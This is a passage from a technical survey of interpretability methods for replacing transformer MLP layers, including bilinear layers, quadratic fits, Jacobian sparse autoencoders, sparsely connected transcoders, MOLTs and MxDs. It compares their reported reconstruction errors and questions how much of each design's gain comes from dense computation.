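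They also checked how many output features can be described this simply, in this model and two others trained on web text, with up to 335 million parameters. One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two eigenvectors most features exceeded 0.75. These correlations again include only tokens where the feature is active, because small values are mostly noise, so they don't show whether the eigenvectors also give low values when the feature is inactive.

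The results depend heavily on the SAE. When Pearce and colleagues trained an SAE for 16 times as long on the same bilinear layer, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's normalised error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The interactions come from the weights, but choosing which output directions to study still requires a dictionary learned from data, and a poor dictionary makes a simple layer look more complicated than it is.

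### Fitting a quadratic to a trained MLP

The MLPs in most existing models have a threshold or a smooth gate, so a bilinear replacement has to approximate them. One way is to train a bilinear layer on an MLP's inputs and outputs. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, instead compute the best linear or quadratic approximation directly from the weights. They assume the input follows a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance, or a mixture of such distributions.

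The linear fit is ordinary least squares, which requires only the average output and the covariance between outputs and inputs. For normally distributed inputs, the covariance between a neuron's output and any input coordinate equals the neuron's average slope times the covariance between its pre-activation and that coordinate. The average slope is a one-dimensional integral that has an exact formula for ReLU and GELU. The quadratic fit adds all products of two inputs as variables, and the averages it requires reduce to integrals of the same kind.

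If the inputs follow a single normal distribution and the layer has ordinary ungated neurons, the answer has a simple form. The best quadratic for the whole layer is the original layer with each neuron's activation function replaced by its own best parabola. For a standard normal input, the parabola for ReLU is

$$\text{ReLU}(x) \approx 0.199 + 0.5x + 0.199x^2.$$

Belrose and Rigg test the method on networks with one hidden layer that classify handwritten digits. Even at the end of training, the quadratic approximations explain more than 95% of the variance in the outputs. The linear approximation gets much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic one barely changes between steps 500 and 1,000, which suggests that the network is learning mostly quadratic structure at that stage. Removing just four directions that the linear fit identified as important cut the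 original ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, which shows that the network relies on them.

Digit images are a favourable case, since a mixture of normal distributions imitates them well enough that people struggle to tell its samples from real ones. Even for digits, the exact quadratic solution for the mixture required too much computation, so Belrose and Rigg started from a fit to standard normal inputs and refined it by gradient descent. A language model's residual stream is larger, and its distribution may not be as simple.

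### Where a parabola fails

How well a quadratic fits a thresholded neuron depends on how often the neuron fires. The table gives the fraction of variance that the best linear and quadratic functions leave unexplained when $x$ is standard normal.

| Function | Inputs above threshold | FVU, best linear fit | FVU, best quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | 50% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 16% | 0.63 | 0.20 |
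| $\text{ReLU}(x-2)$ | 2.3% | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| $\text{ReLU}(x-3)$ | 0.13% | 0.99 | 0.94 |

A parabola has constant curvature, so it can't be flat over most inputs and then rise. The best quadratic fit to $\text{ReLU}(x-2)$ is about $-0.019+0.023x+0.027x^2$. It gives 0.29 instead of 1 at $x=3$, and more than half that much, 0.16, at $x=-3$, where the true value is 0.

A whole layer can be much closer to quadratic than its neurons are. Suppose 1,000 neurons of the form $\text{ReLU}(x_i-2)$ write the same vector with equal weight, and the inputs $x_i$ of any two have a correlation of 0.1. Their linear parts largely add up and the parts that a quadratic misses largely average out, so the FVU is at most about 0.10 for the sum, compared with 0.65 for a single neuron. This may partly explain why quadratics do well on trained networks. The averaging doesn't help when an output depends on a few rarely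 active neurons, so a low average error can hide large errors on the rare, narrow behaviours that sparse features are supposed to isolate.

The normal distribution also matters. If an input had only two possible values, "absent" and "present", a straight line would fit any threshold perfectly. In a real model, interference from other features spreads out the "absent" value. A threshold removes this interference, but a line or a parabola passes it on to the output.

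A quadratic reproduces $x_1x_2$ exactly, while the best linear fit explains none of its variance when the inputs are independent and have mean zero. Four ReLU units that read $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ and their negatives, with no thresholds, approximate the product with an FVU of about 0.12 for independent standard normal inputs, and two of them are active at a time. If the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, one unit computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ gives the product exactly. The advantage of a bilinear unit is therefore largest when the layer multiplies continuous quantities, and it disappears when the layer computes an AND of two binary inputs.

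### Gated neurons at high activation

The neurons in Llama and Qwen models are already close to bilinear when they fire strongly. Their function $\sigma(g)$ is $g$ times a sigmoid of $g$, so the activation is

$$\sigma(g)\,u = \text{sigmoid}(g)\times g\,u,$$

the bilinear product times a soft switch. The switch is 0.73 at $g=1$, 0.88 at $g=2$ and 0.98 at $g=4$. An activation can be large because $u$ is large while $g$ is small, but most very large products need both factors to be large, and then the switch has almost no effect.

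A blog post by guydar, *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."*, uses this to relate the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer to the SwiGLU layer with the same weights. When an input direction $x$ that strongly drives some output of the bilinear layer is scaled up, each switch tends to 1 or 0, depending on the sign of that neuron's gate. For $-x$ every switch takes the opposite value, so the neurons on for $x$ and those on for $-x$ together make up the whole bilinear sum. At least one of the two inputs must therefore keep half or more of the original effect. As guydar notes, the proof needs inputs of unlimited size, which real models don't have, and the SwiGLU layer may respond even more strongly to directions the bilinear analysis misses.

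A gated neuron that is nearly bilinear at high activation can still be hard to replace with a bilinear one, because the replacement must also be accurate on tokens where the gate is closed. If $g$ and $u$ are both $-3$, their product is $9$, while the gated neuron outputs about $0.4$. With ReLU as a simple stand-in for $\sigma$, and $g$ and $u$ independent and standard normal, the best quadratic approximation to $\text{ReLU}(g)\,u$ leaves 18% of the variance unexplained. For a gate that opens only above 2, it leaves about 90% unexplained.

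### Bilinear autoencoders

A bilinear autoencoder replaces the thresholded units of an SAE with products. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each unit, called a latent, computes $(l_j\cdot x)(r_j\cdot x)$. The model reconstructs $xx^{\top}$, the matrix of products of all pairs of entries of the activation vector $x$, rather than $x$ itself. For the 1,024-dimensional activations in Qwen3 0.6B, this matrix has about a million entries. Training never builds it, because the squared error can be computed from dot products between latents and inputs alone. The matrix doesn't preserve the overall sign of $x$, since $x$ and $-x$ have the same products.

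These latents have no threshold, so training encourages sparsity by penalizing latents whose activation is spread evenly over tokens. Dooms and Gauderis made the latents considerably sparser by this measure without worsening the reconstruction. But about 2% of latents remained dense even under a strong penalty, and the rest are only small on most tokens, whereas a thresholded unit would be exactly zero.

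One reason to use quadratic units is that some concepts seem to occupy curved shapes instead of single directions. If a model places the ten digits on a circle, an SAE needs several features to cover it, each responding to part of the circle. A single quadratic latent can respond to all the digits, because the sum of two squares, $(q_1\cdot x)^2+(q_2\cdot x)^2$, is the squared distance from the centre within the plane of the circle. The latent's activation indicates that a digit is present, $q_1$ and $q_2$ define the plane, and the position of $x$ in that plane determines which digit it is.

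Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compare three versions of a bilinear autoencoder on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Each latent is one product in the atomic version, a combination of about 16 products on average in the composite version, and a combination of any number of products in the quadratic version. In every layer they tested, reconstruction error falls from atomic to composite to quadratic. However, the latents also become harder to interpret. Five dimensions capture most of a typical composite latent, while most quadratic latents have full rank. So the data alone doesn't produce simple latents, and much of the simplicity of the composite latents comes from the limit on combining products.

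In Dooms and colleagues' viewer, one composite latent responds to mentions of the United States, with separate small clusters for the tokens of "U.S.". Another is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on other uses of "for". The researchers hand-picked these examples and leave interventions on the latents to future work, so it is not yet known whether the model uses these shapes.

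They also argue that squares are naturally sparse, because for a random unit vector $x$ in 1,024 dimensions, $(w\cdot x)^2>\tfrac12$ is dozens of orders of magnitude less likely than $w\cdot x>\tfrac12$. But the squared condition is the same as $|w\cdot x|>0.71$, so the comparison uses two different cutoffs. An ordinary unit with a threshold of 0.71 would fire on half as many inputs as the squared one. The selectivity comes from the cutoff, which bilinear latents don't have.

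### Products with a threshold

A sparse bilinear transcoder would put the cutoff back, after the product:

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}\big((l_i\cdot x+b_i)(r_i\cdot x+c_i)-\theta_i\big), \qquad \hat y = \sum_i z_i\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A single thresholded dot product can't detect when a sum $s$ is exactly 5, but a product of two linear terms followed by a ReLU can. For whole-number sums, the product $(s-4)(6-s)$ is positive only at 5, but it falls to $-24$ at 0 and $-168$ at 18. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the unit fires only at 5.

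Setting $r_i=0$ and $c_i=1$ reduces such a unit to an ordinary transcoder feature, which is a single linear function with a threshold. However, each unit stores about $3d$ numbers instead of $2d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, so a layer with the same number of parameters would have a third fewer units. Training also has to find the product. Bilinear transcoders already exist for a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia.

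The product doesn't remove the rank limit. An active unit's derivative is

$$d_i\,\big[(r_i\cdot x+c_i)\,l_i + (l_i\cdot x+b_i)\,r_i\big]^{\top}.$$

The vector in brackets can point anywhere in the plane of $l_i$ and $r_i$, depending on the input, whereas an ordinary feature always reads the same direction. But each unit writes only along $d_i$, so $K$ active units give a Jacobian of rank at most $K$, as in a transcoder. One direction can control how strongly another passes through a unit, but reproducing the switched matrix $A$ would still take at least 512 active units. A transform with a single gate needs only one active unit, while a dense bilinear layer reproduces $A$ by giving up sparsity.

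## Two-stage sparse replacements

In a sparse bilinear transcoder, each unit computes a product before applying its threshold. A layer can also recover more of the MLP's computation by applying ordinary thresholded features in two steps, where the second step takes the first step's outputs as input. The second step can go in three places. A stacked layer puts it directly after a transcoder's features. Jacobian sparse autoencoders put one dictionary before the MLP and another after it, and make the connections between them sparse. Sparsely connected transcoders use the features of later layers as the second step and limit each feature to a few inputs.

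### A second thresholded layer

The stacked version computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1), \qquad z = \text{ReLU}(W_2h+b_2), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The natural objective extends the transcoder's with a penalty for each step:

$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-\hat y\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|h\|_1 + \lambda_2\|z\|_1.$$

Without the first penalty, $h$ could become a dense hidden layer, and the features in $z$ would be about as hard to trace as if they were computed from the original neurons.

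Nobody seems to have published a test of such a layer as a replacement for an MLP. In the closest attempt, which was informal, researchers started with an SAE trained on an MLP's output. They then trained a transcoder for the same MLP, with an extra penalty on the weights connecting the transcoder's features to the SAE's. A transcoder followed by an SAE is a stacked layer, with $W_2$ equal to the SAE's encoder times the transcoder's decoder. The transcoder features often responded to several unrelated things and the connections looked strange, so the researchers set the idea aside.

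With a second step, the rank of the layer's Jacobian is still at most the number of active units in either step. The Jacobian is $W_{\text{dec}}D_2W_2D_1W_1$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal 0/1 matrices that mark the active units. The rank-512 matrix that a context switches on therefore still needs at least 512 active units in each step.

The second step can make the switch more reliable, though. In a transcoder, a context signal of 1.1 instead of 1 corrupts every coefficient. Two first-step units can turn the signal $c$ into a clean switch:

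$$g = 2\,\text{ReLU}(c-\tfrac14) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(c-\tfrac34).$$

Here $g$ is 0 when $c$ is below $\tfrac14$ and 1 when $c$ is above $\tfrac34$. The second-step units then compute $\text{ReLU}(v_j\cdot x + Mg - M)$, which is the same for $c = 1.1$ as for $c = 1$. But these units have to read $x$ directly, because if they can read only $h$, the first step must pass along every coefficient $v_j\cdot x$. That keeps about 512 units active at every token, whether or not the token is in the context.

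### Any of one group with any of another

Suppose a layer should write "veterinary" when the text has mentioned at least one of $n$ animals and at least one of $n$ illnesses. The text can mention several animals. Each animal and each illness has an input feature that is 1 if the text has mentioned it and 0 otherwise. Let $A$ and $C$ be the numbers of animals and illnesses mentioned.

A single feature that computes $\text{ReLU}(A+C-1)$ fires for one animal and one illness, but also for two animals and no illness. Changing the weights doesn't help. Under the parallelogram constraint, a feature that fires for cat with fever and for dog with rash must also fire for cat with dog or for fever with rash.

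The obvious transcoder therefore has one feature for each pair, $\text{ReLU}(a_i+c_j-1)$, which takes $n^2$ features, or 100 for $n=10$. Two steps take five. Four first-step units clip the two counts at 1, using

$$\min(A,1) = \text{ReLU}(A)-\text{ReLU}(A-1)$$

and the same expression for $C$. The final unit is $\text{ReLU}(\min(A,1)+\min(C,1)-1)$. If members of a group never occur together, $A$ and $C$ never exceed 1, and the single feature $\text{ReLU}(A+C-1)$ is already correct. The second step matters only when they do.

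Even then, 100 features is far from the minimum for a transcoder. Its features can write along the same direction with opposite signs, and three of them are enough:

$$\text{ReLU}(A+C-1) - \text{ReLU}(A-1) - \text{ReLU}(C-1).$$

With two animals and no illness, the first term is 1 and the second cancels it. This expression equals the output of the two-step layer for all non-negative values of $A$ and $C$, including fractions.

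| Layer | Features for $n=10$ | Output: one A, one C | Output: two A, no C | Output: three A, two C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for the total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One feature per pair | 100 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Three features that cancel | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two steps | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With two groups, the case for a second step depends on how easy the features are to interpret. The final unit of the two-step layer fires only when an animal and an illness are both present, and a person could label it correctly from examples of the text that activates it. In the three-feature version, the first feature also fires on text about a cat and a dog, and a person has to notice that another feature cancels it.

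With more groups, the second step can also reduce the number of features. The three-feature expression generalises to an alternating sum over all nonempty sets of groups, which takes $2^m-1$ features for $m$ groups, while two steps take $2m+1$. For five groups, this is 31 features compared with 11, although a one-step version with fewer than 31 might exist.

### Deeper sparse autoencoders

Most of the experimental evidence on extra layers comes from autoencoders. One researcher trained SAEs on GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8, with one or two dense ReLU layers on each side of the sparse layer. At the same L0, the version with one dense layer on each side reconstructed better than an ordinary SAE, as expected from a more expressive model. The deeper versions scored at least as high as the ordinary SAE on two automated interpretability tests, and slightly higher on one of them.

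These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Deeper versions had more dead features (those that had not fired on the last 1.5 million inputs), which the scoring method leaves out. The comparison also didn't hold the number of parameters constant, and the scores give little information about how a feature is computed.

In the discussion that followed, another researcher objected that the extra nonlinearities complicate circuits, since a signal passes through one nonlinearity in a normal SAE and three in a deep one. The researcher who ran the experiments agreed, and suggested that losing this fine-grained tracing might be acceptable if the features were better. That tradeoff makes less sense for a replacement layer, because researchers replace the MLP in order to trace influence through it. Two sparse steps complicate tracing less than dense layers do, since each step has few active units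 and all of them could be nodes in a graph, but the number of paths still grows.

Stacking sparse layers also reduces error, though widening a single layer may reduce it as much. In an informal run on one MLP layer of an 8-million-parameter model, five stacked TopK layers with residual connections, apparently trained as an autoencoder, left 84% less variance unexplained than one layer did. A single layer five times as wide, with five times as many active features, gave a similar reduction. The number of dead features again grew with depth, although a lower learning rate reduced it to about 3% of features.

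### Sparse connections across the original MLP

Sparse dictionaries before and after an MLP give readable inputs and outputs, but each output feature may depend on a great many input features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the two dictionaries together so that the dependence is sparse too. They consider the function from the input dictionary's activations $s_x$ to the output dictionary's activations $s_y$:

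$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k.$$

Reading from right to left, $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ largest input activations, $d_x$ decodes them into a vector, $f$ is the original MLP, and $e_y$ encodes the result with the second dictionary. The loss is

$$\mathcal L = \text{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|.$$

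The last term penalises the entries of the Jacobian between features, which pushes most of them towards zero. With $\lambda=0$, the method trains two ordinary SAEs.

With 32,000 features on each side, this Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But only $k$ features are active on each side, so at most $k^2$ entries are nonzero, or 1,024 for $k=32$. For an MLP with ungated neurons, Farnik and colleagues compute them directly as

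$$J = W_y^{\text{enc}}W_2\;\text{diag}\big(\phi'(u)\big)\;W_1W_x^{\text{dec}},$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weights, $u$ holds its neurons' inputs, $\phi$ is their activation function, and the dictionary matrices include only active features. Training a pair of dictionaries on Pythia 70M took 72 minutes, against 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

On Pythia 410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries, while reconstruction, the model's loss and automated interpretability scores stayed close to those of ordinary SAEs. Too strong a penalty degraded the dictionaries, almost entirely on the output side. A copy of the model with randomly re-initialised weights served as a control, one that many interpretability scores fail. The trained model had much sparser Jacobians than this copy, and the penalty increased sparsity more in the trained model, so the sparsity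 at least partly reflects something the model learned.

A pair of Jacobian SAEs describes which output features depend on which input features at each token. It is not a replacement layer, because the original MLP remains in the middle of $f_s$ and its thousands of dense neurons still do the computing. A MOLT also sits between two SAEs, but it computes with its own matrices. Farnik and colleagues consider a meaningful numerical comparison with transcoders impossible for now, because transcoders sparsify the hidden units and Jacobian SAEs sparsify the connections.

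### What a sparse Jacobian can miss

A derivative describes only small changes. To test whether it also predicts larger ones, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation (the median activation was 2.5) and measured the change in an output feature. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly. Most of the functions from one input feature to one output feature were linear, and many of the others were flat up to a threshold and linear above it.

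This test changes one input feature at a time, so it can't detect interactions. If an output feature computes the product $ab$, subtracting 1 from $a$ changes the output by exactly $-b$, as the derivative predicts. The function therefore passes the test, even though the influence of $a$ depends entirely on $b$. For the any-of function with two animals and one illness present, removing either animal alone changes nothing, so the derivatives for both animals are zero. A sparse Jacobian would omit the animals from the explanation, although the output would disappear if both were removed.

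*MOSAIC* (2026), a paper on finding causal factors in scientific time series, argues that a Jacobian penalty on a dense network doesn't structurally prevent factors from interacting, because the network can route information through higher-order terms. It instead uses an additive network, which prevents interactions by passing each factor through its own function and summing the results. An MLP replacement couldn't adopt this design as is, because products and conjunctions are part of what the MLP computes.

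An independent test found smaller gains from Jacobian SAEs. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) rank the connections between two dictionaries by importance, remove the less important ones, and plot how much the model's predictions change as fewer remain. The score is the area under this curve, so lower is better. On a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary TopK SAEs in total across MLP layers. They were 24.5% better in the second layer and 9.6% better in the third, but 14% worse in the last. In the first layer their score was about seven times as high, which Fillingham and colleagues attribute to poor tuning. This hardly affects the total because first-layer scores are tiny. Fillingham and colleagues also report that Jacobian SAEs can't be trained effectively across a whole transformer block.

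Their alternative, the staircase SAE, lets the dictionary at each layer reuse all the features of earlier dictionaries. Across whole transformer blocks, its score (lower is better) is 63% better than an ordinary SAE's when divided by the number of possible connections, but 29% worse when undivided. In the last block, a staircase pair has 20 times as many possible connections as an ordinary pair, and its undivided score is more than twice as high. Possible connections improve the divided score even if they go unused, but a person reading the circuit has to deal with all the connections that are used.

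### Predicting the next sparse code

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train each layer's sparse features to predict those of the next layer. Their method covers whole model layers, attention included, instead of single MLPs. If $h^{(t)}$ is the residual stream entering layer $t$, then

$$z^{(t)} = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}h^{(t)}+b_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}), \qquad \hat h^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}z^{(t)}+b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}.$$

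The method encodes $\hat h^{(t+1)}$ with the next layer's encoder, applies TopK again, and minimises the squared distance between the result and that layer's true sparse code. Training starts by predicting the dense vector with 64 active features, then switches to the sparse target with 32, working backwards from the last layer.

A control on GPT-2 Large continued to predict the dense vector, with the same starting point and number of training steps as the version with the sparse target. The control had a slightly lower FVU, 0.137 against 0.142, but the sparse target cut the KL divergence of the model's output from 0.068 to 0.046. It also raised the share of a feature's total connection weight held by its five strongest connections to the next layer, from 31.4% to 54.5%.

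Another control suggests that concentrated weights don't ensure an accurate sparse map. Kaneko and colleagues replaced the path through the dense vector with a direct matrix from one sparse code to the next. Averaged over eight models, the direct matrix had 76.6% of its weight in the top five connections, against 53.7% for the full method. Yet its output KL was 0.185, compared with 0.048 for the full method and 0.208 for copying the previous layer's stream. The direct matrix had no decoder of its own, so they fitted one afterwards, which may account for part of the gap.

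### Transcoders with few connections

A Jacobian SAE can use different strong connections at every token. A sparsely connected transcoder fixes them for the whole dataset, so that two features are either always connected or never. As in an attribution graph, a feature's pre-threshold value is a weighted sum of earlier features' activations, plus error terms. The weights are $V = W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{down}}W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{up}}$ in the simplest case, where "up" is the earlier dictionary and "down" the later one. The method multiplies each by a learned mask of ones and zeros:

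$$\tilde z^{\text{down}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{up}}\big(M\odot V\big)\,\tilde z^{\text{up}}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the transcoder's activation function, and the sum leaves out biases and error terms. The loss has four parts. The first trains the unmasked transcoders to reconstruct MLP and attention outputs, and the second trains the masked ones to do the same. The third keeps the masked version close to the unmasked one, and the fourth penalises the number of connections.

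The only reported experiment is a preliminary one on the six-layer Pythia 70M, with cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention layers. Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, then levelled off. Because the masked version drops the error terms, errors build up from layer to layer even with every connection in place. Many features died during training, but they also died in ordinary dictionaries with the same settings, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against the idea itself. In a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, most sampled features had recognisable patterns. One fired on capitalised words after "of" and had 169 connections, which is too many for a simple explanation. The researcher expected clear gains in interpretability only below about 20 connections.

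Feature splitting accounts for some of these connections. A later feature about animals might need separate links to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and many others, because the earlier dictionary has no single "animal" feature. The clipping units in the any-of example group such features within one layer. A sparsely connected transcoder can't, because features in the same layer don't feed one another and each has only one threshold. It needs two of the model's layers to build a two-step computation, even if the model performs both steps in a single MLP.

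Dead features may be the easier problem. The training objective in *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for cross-layer transcoders, includes the term

$$\lambda_1\sum_{\ell}\text{ReLU}\big(e^{\tau}-h_\ell^{\text{pre}}\big)\,\|W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\|,$$

where $h_\ell^{\text{pre}}$ are the features' pre-threshold values in layer $\ell$ and $e^{\tau}$ is a threshold. It pushes up features that sit below the threshold, so that they get a chance to fire again.

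Memory use is harder to reduce. For Llama 3.2 1B, with 16 layers and 98,304 features in each, *CLT-Forge* puts the size of an ordinary cross-layer transcoder at about 27.4 billion parameters. A full mask between the features of two layers would have 9.7 billion entries, and masks for all 120 pairs of layers would have about 1.2 trillion. One untested remedy is to train without masks at first, then keep only about 1,000 candidate connections for each feature, all to features that tend to fire with it.

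## Whether a richer layer removes the error or hides it

Few researchers have tried two-stage layers as replacements for an MLP. Most measurements of the other richer designs show a lower error than a transcoder has with the same number of active units. The error may fall because the new units match operations the MLP performs, such as a matrix it applies to Spanish text. It may also fall because the new layer contains a dense computation that fits whatever its sparse units miss. A transcoder leaves that remainder in the error term, where it is clearly unexplained. If a skip path, a shared expert or a rank-512 matrix computes the remainder instead, the error term shrinks, but nobody understands the model any better.

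### Lower error at the same L0

Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders of matched sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They increased training steps in proportion to size, so the largest runs, with 32 times the parameters of the smallest, used 1,024 times the compute. At a given L0, MOLTs had significantly lower squared error than transcoders of the same size, and even the smallest MOLTs did better than the largest transcoders.

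Those transcoders had about 10 million features, so the smallest MOLTs were about the size of a transcoder with 310,000 features and had roughly 3,800 transforms. The factor of 1,024 is probably less reliable than the comparison at equal size, because the transcoders' error levelled off in the larger runs, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning may be the cause.

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* tests MxDs more broadly, on GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B, with 108 sparse layers in all and 480 million tokens of training text. Oldfield and colleagues set the number of experts so that each MxD had as many parameters as the transcoder it was compared with, from 37.7 million in GPT-2 to 604 million in Llama. The skip transcoders were slightly larger, by 10 million parameters in Llama. At every $K$, replacing an MLP with an MxD gave a lower next-token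 loss than replacing it with either kind of transcoder. At the smallest $K$, the MxDs' normalised error was up to ten times lower than the transcoders'.

The MxD paper also compares the text the models generate. It takes the first four words of 512 web snippets, lets the original model continue each one for 32 tokens, and measures how long a model with a replaced MLP keeps producing the same words. MxDs matched the original far longer than transcoders or skip transcoders did. In the eight examples printed for Pythia 410M, the MxD continuation agrees with the original in seven, the transcoder continuation in three and the skip transcoder continuation in one. For GPT-2 the counts are four, none and one.

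Oldfield and colleagues treat accurate reconstruction as some evidence that the learned parts together do what the MLP does, and they warn that a poor imitation may miss important details. Both points seem right, but the evidence concerns the parts together, and someone who wants to interpret one expert also has to know how much the experts contribute to the reconstruction.

### What one active unit brings with it

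L0 counts units regardless of their size. For each kind of layer, the table counts the parameters that shape the output at one token, excluding those of inactive units. These counts are for hypothetical layers that each replace an MLP in Gemma 3 4B, with the same 1.3 billion parameters as the public transcoder and 47 units active per token.

| Layer | Active units | Numbers used at one token |
|---|---|---|
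| Transcoder | 47 features | 0.24 million |
| Skip transcoder | 47 features | 6.8 million |
| MOLT | 47 transforms | 7.8 million (all of rank 32) to 123 million (all of rank 512) |
| MxD | 47 experts | 79 million |
| Original MLP | 10,240 neurons | 79 million |

At equal L0, a MOLT computes with at least 32 times as many numbers as a transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues found that transforms of higher rank tend to fire more often, so the true ratio is higher. A transcoder with about 1,500 active features would use as many numbers as 47 transforms of rank 32, and it would surely have a lower error than one with 47 active features. The published comparison doesn't show how much of the MOLT's advantage would remain against the denser transcoder.

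A good argument for the MOLT, though, is that a single gate over a rank-32 matrix is more restrictive than 32 separate features, since all 32 directions have to switch on together. If the MLP didn't work roughly like that, the restriction should reduce accuracy, and a MOLT with 1/32 of the parameters should not do better.

The argument is weaker for transforms that are almost always active. A rank-512 transform that is active on nine tokens in ten is nearly a skip path, and a handful of these could account for much of the error reduction without revealing any specific operation. But Lindsey and colleagues also found high-rank transforms that fire under recognisable conditions, including one on full stops and one on Spanish text. They could measure how much of the fit comes from these transforms, and how much from the almost always active ones, by removing transforms in order of firing rate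 and retraining.

### The shared part of an MxD

An MxD uses slightly more numbers per token than the MLP it replaces, because its dense hidden layer is as wide as the original. Some results suggest that this hidden layer accounts for much of the MxD's ability to reproduce the MLP's output.

The loss hardly depends on $K$, the number of experts open at each token. Oldfield and colleagues present this as a strength, since sparser layers are easier to read. But if the experts did most of the computation, closing most of them should raise the loss. Either a few high-rank experts are enough at each token, or the hidden layer does most of the computation whichever experts are open. The error drops a lot when the hidden units copy the original MLP's activation function, which suggests the second explanation.

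The shared expert, which is active at every token, is a second sign. Oldfield and colleagues consider it harmless or even useful, and note that recent mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 include one by design. Drawing $K$ at random between 16 and 48 during training largely removes the shared expert.

Removing the shared expert does not necessarily remove the shared computation. Let $m$ be the average of the experts' scaling vectors, so that $c_n = m+\delta_n$. Then

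$$\text{MxD}(x) = \Big(\sum_n a_n\Big)\,m\odot Dz \;+\; \Big(\sum_n a_n\,\delta_n\Big)\odot Dz.$$

The left-hand term is a dense MLP multiplied by one number, and the MLP is the same whichever experts are active. Only the right-hand term distinguishes one expert from another. Thirty-two experts can produce $m$ together as easily as one can alone, so training with a random $K$ leaves open how large the left-hand term is. A direct test would be to set every $\delta_n$ to zero and measure the rise in error. If the error barely rose, the MxD would be a dense MLP with small adjustments.

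An experiment with low-rank experts seems at first to show that the experts matter. Oldfield and colleagues trained a related layer that computes

$$W\big((Ca)\odot(Dz)\big),$$

where $Ca$ and $Dz$ now have $R$ entries each and $W$ maps them to the output. With $R$ equal to the output width and $W$ the identity, this is an MxD. At 32 active experts and a fixed parameter count, the layer preserved the model's loss well when $R$ was near the full width and clearly less well as $R$ fell. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the most faithful approximations need full-rank experts.

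But $W$ is the same at every token, so $R$ also limits the space the whole layer can write to. The loss may have risen simply because the MLP's outputs span many dimensions across all text, which is little evidence of the rank any one context needs. Even the low-rank versions, which kept the dense hidden layer, did far better than transcoders.

### How much of the gain is a linear map

Skip transcoders keep their dense part visible as a single fixed matrix. Paulo and colleagues measured the percentage increase in next-token loss when a sparse layer replaces an MLP. The SAEs in their comparison have the easier task because they receive the MLP's output as input.

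| Model | Features | $K$ | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

The skip path helps in every row, but only the two Pythia 160M rows compare it with a plain transcoder. In those rows, the plain transcoder does worse with 64 active features than with 32, which should not happen if both runs trained equally well. Training noise may therefore shift results by a couple of tenths of a point. The skip path's gains of 0.50 and 0.87 points are larger than that, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

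Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the skip matrix with a linear approximation of the MLP, either learned or computed from the weights. If the two matrices agree, the skip path can be described simply as the MLP's best linear approximation, and the features account for the rest. If they differ a lot, the skip matrix is also compensating for the features' errors.

A linear baseline would make every error in this section easier to interpret. In GPT-2's block 2, where a linear map explains 99.6% of the variance according to *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, a replacement layer with an FVU of 0.004 may have captured nothing nonlinear. In block 8, where the linear map leaves 78% of the variance unexplained, an FVU of 0.10 would mean the layer explains 87% of what the linear map misses. Dividing a replacement layer's FVU by that of the best linear map would put the two blocks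 on the same scale.

### A bilinear result to treat with care

The model card *Pythia-410m Bilinear MLP Transcoders* reports an average FVU of 0.066 over all 24 layers, after 3,000 training batches per layer. FVU is lowest in the first layer, at 0.0075, and highest in the next two, at about 0.17. Taken at face value, this would be strong evidence that a bilinear layer can replace an MLP in a trained language model.

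The architecture on the card is not a general bilinear layer, however. The printed formula multiplies the 1,024 entries of the input by the 4,096 entries of $W_{\text{right}}x$ one by one, which is impossible because the lengths differ. The printed code avoids the mismatch by forming every product of an input entry with a hidden entry and then adding up over the input entries. The result is

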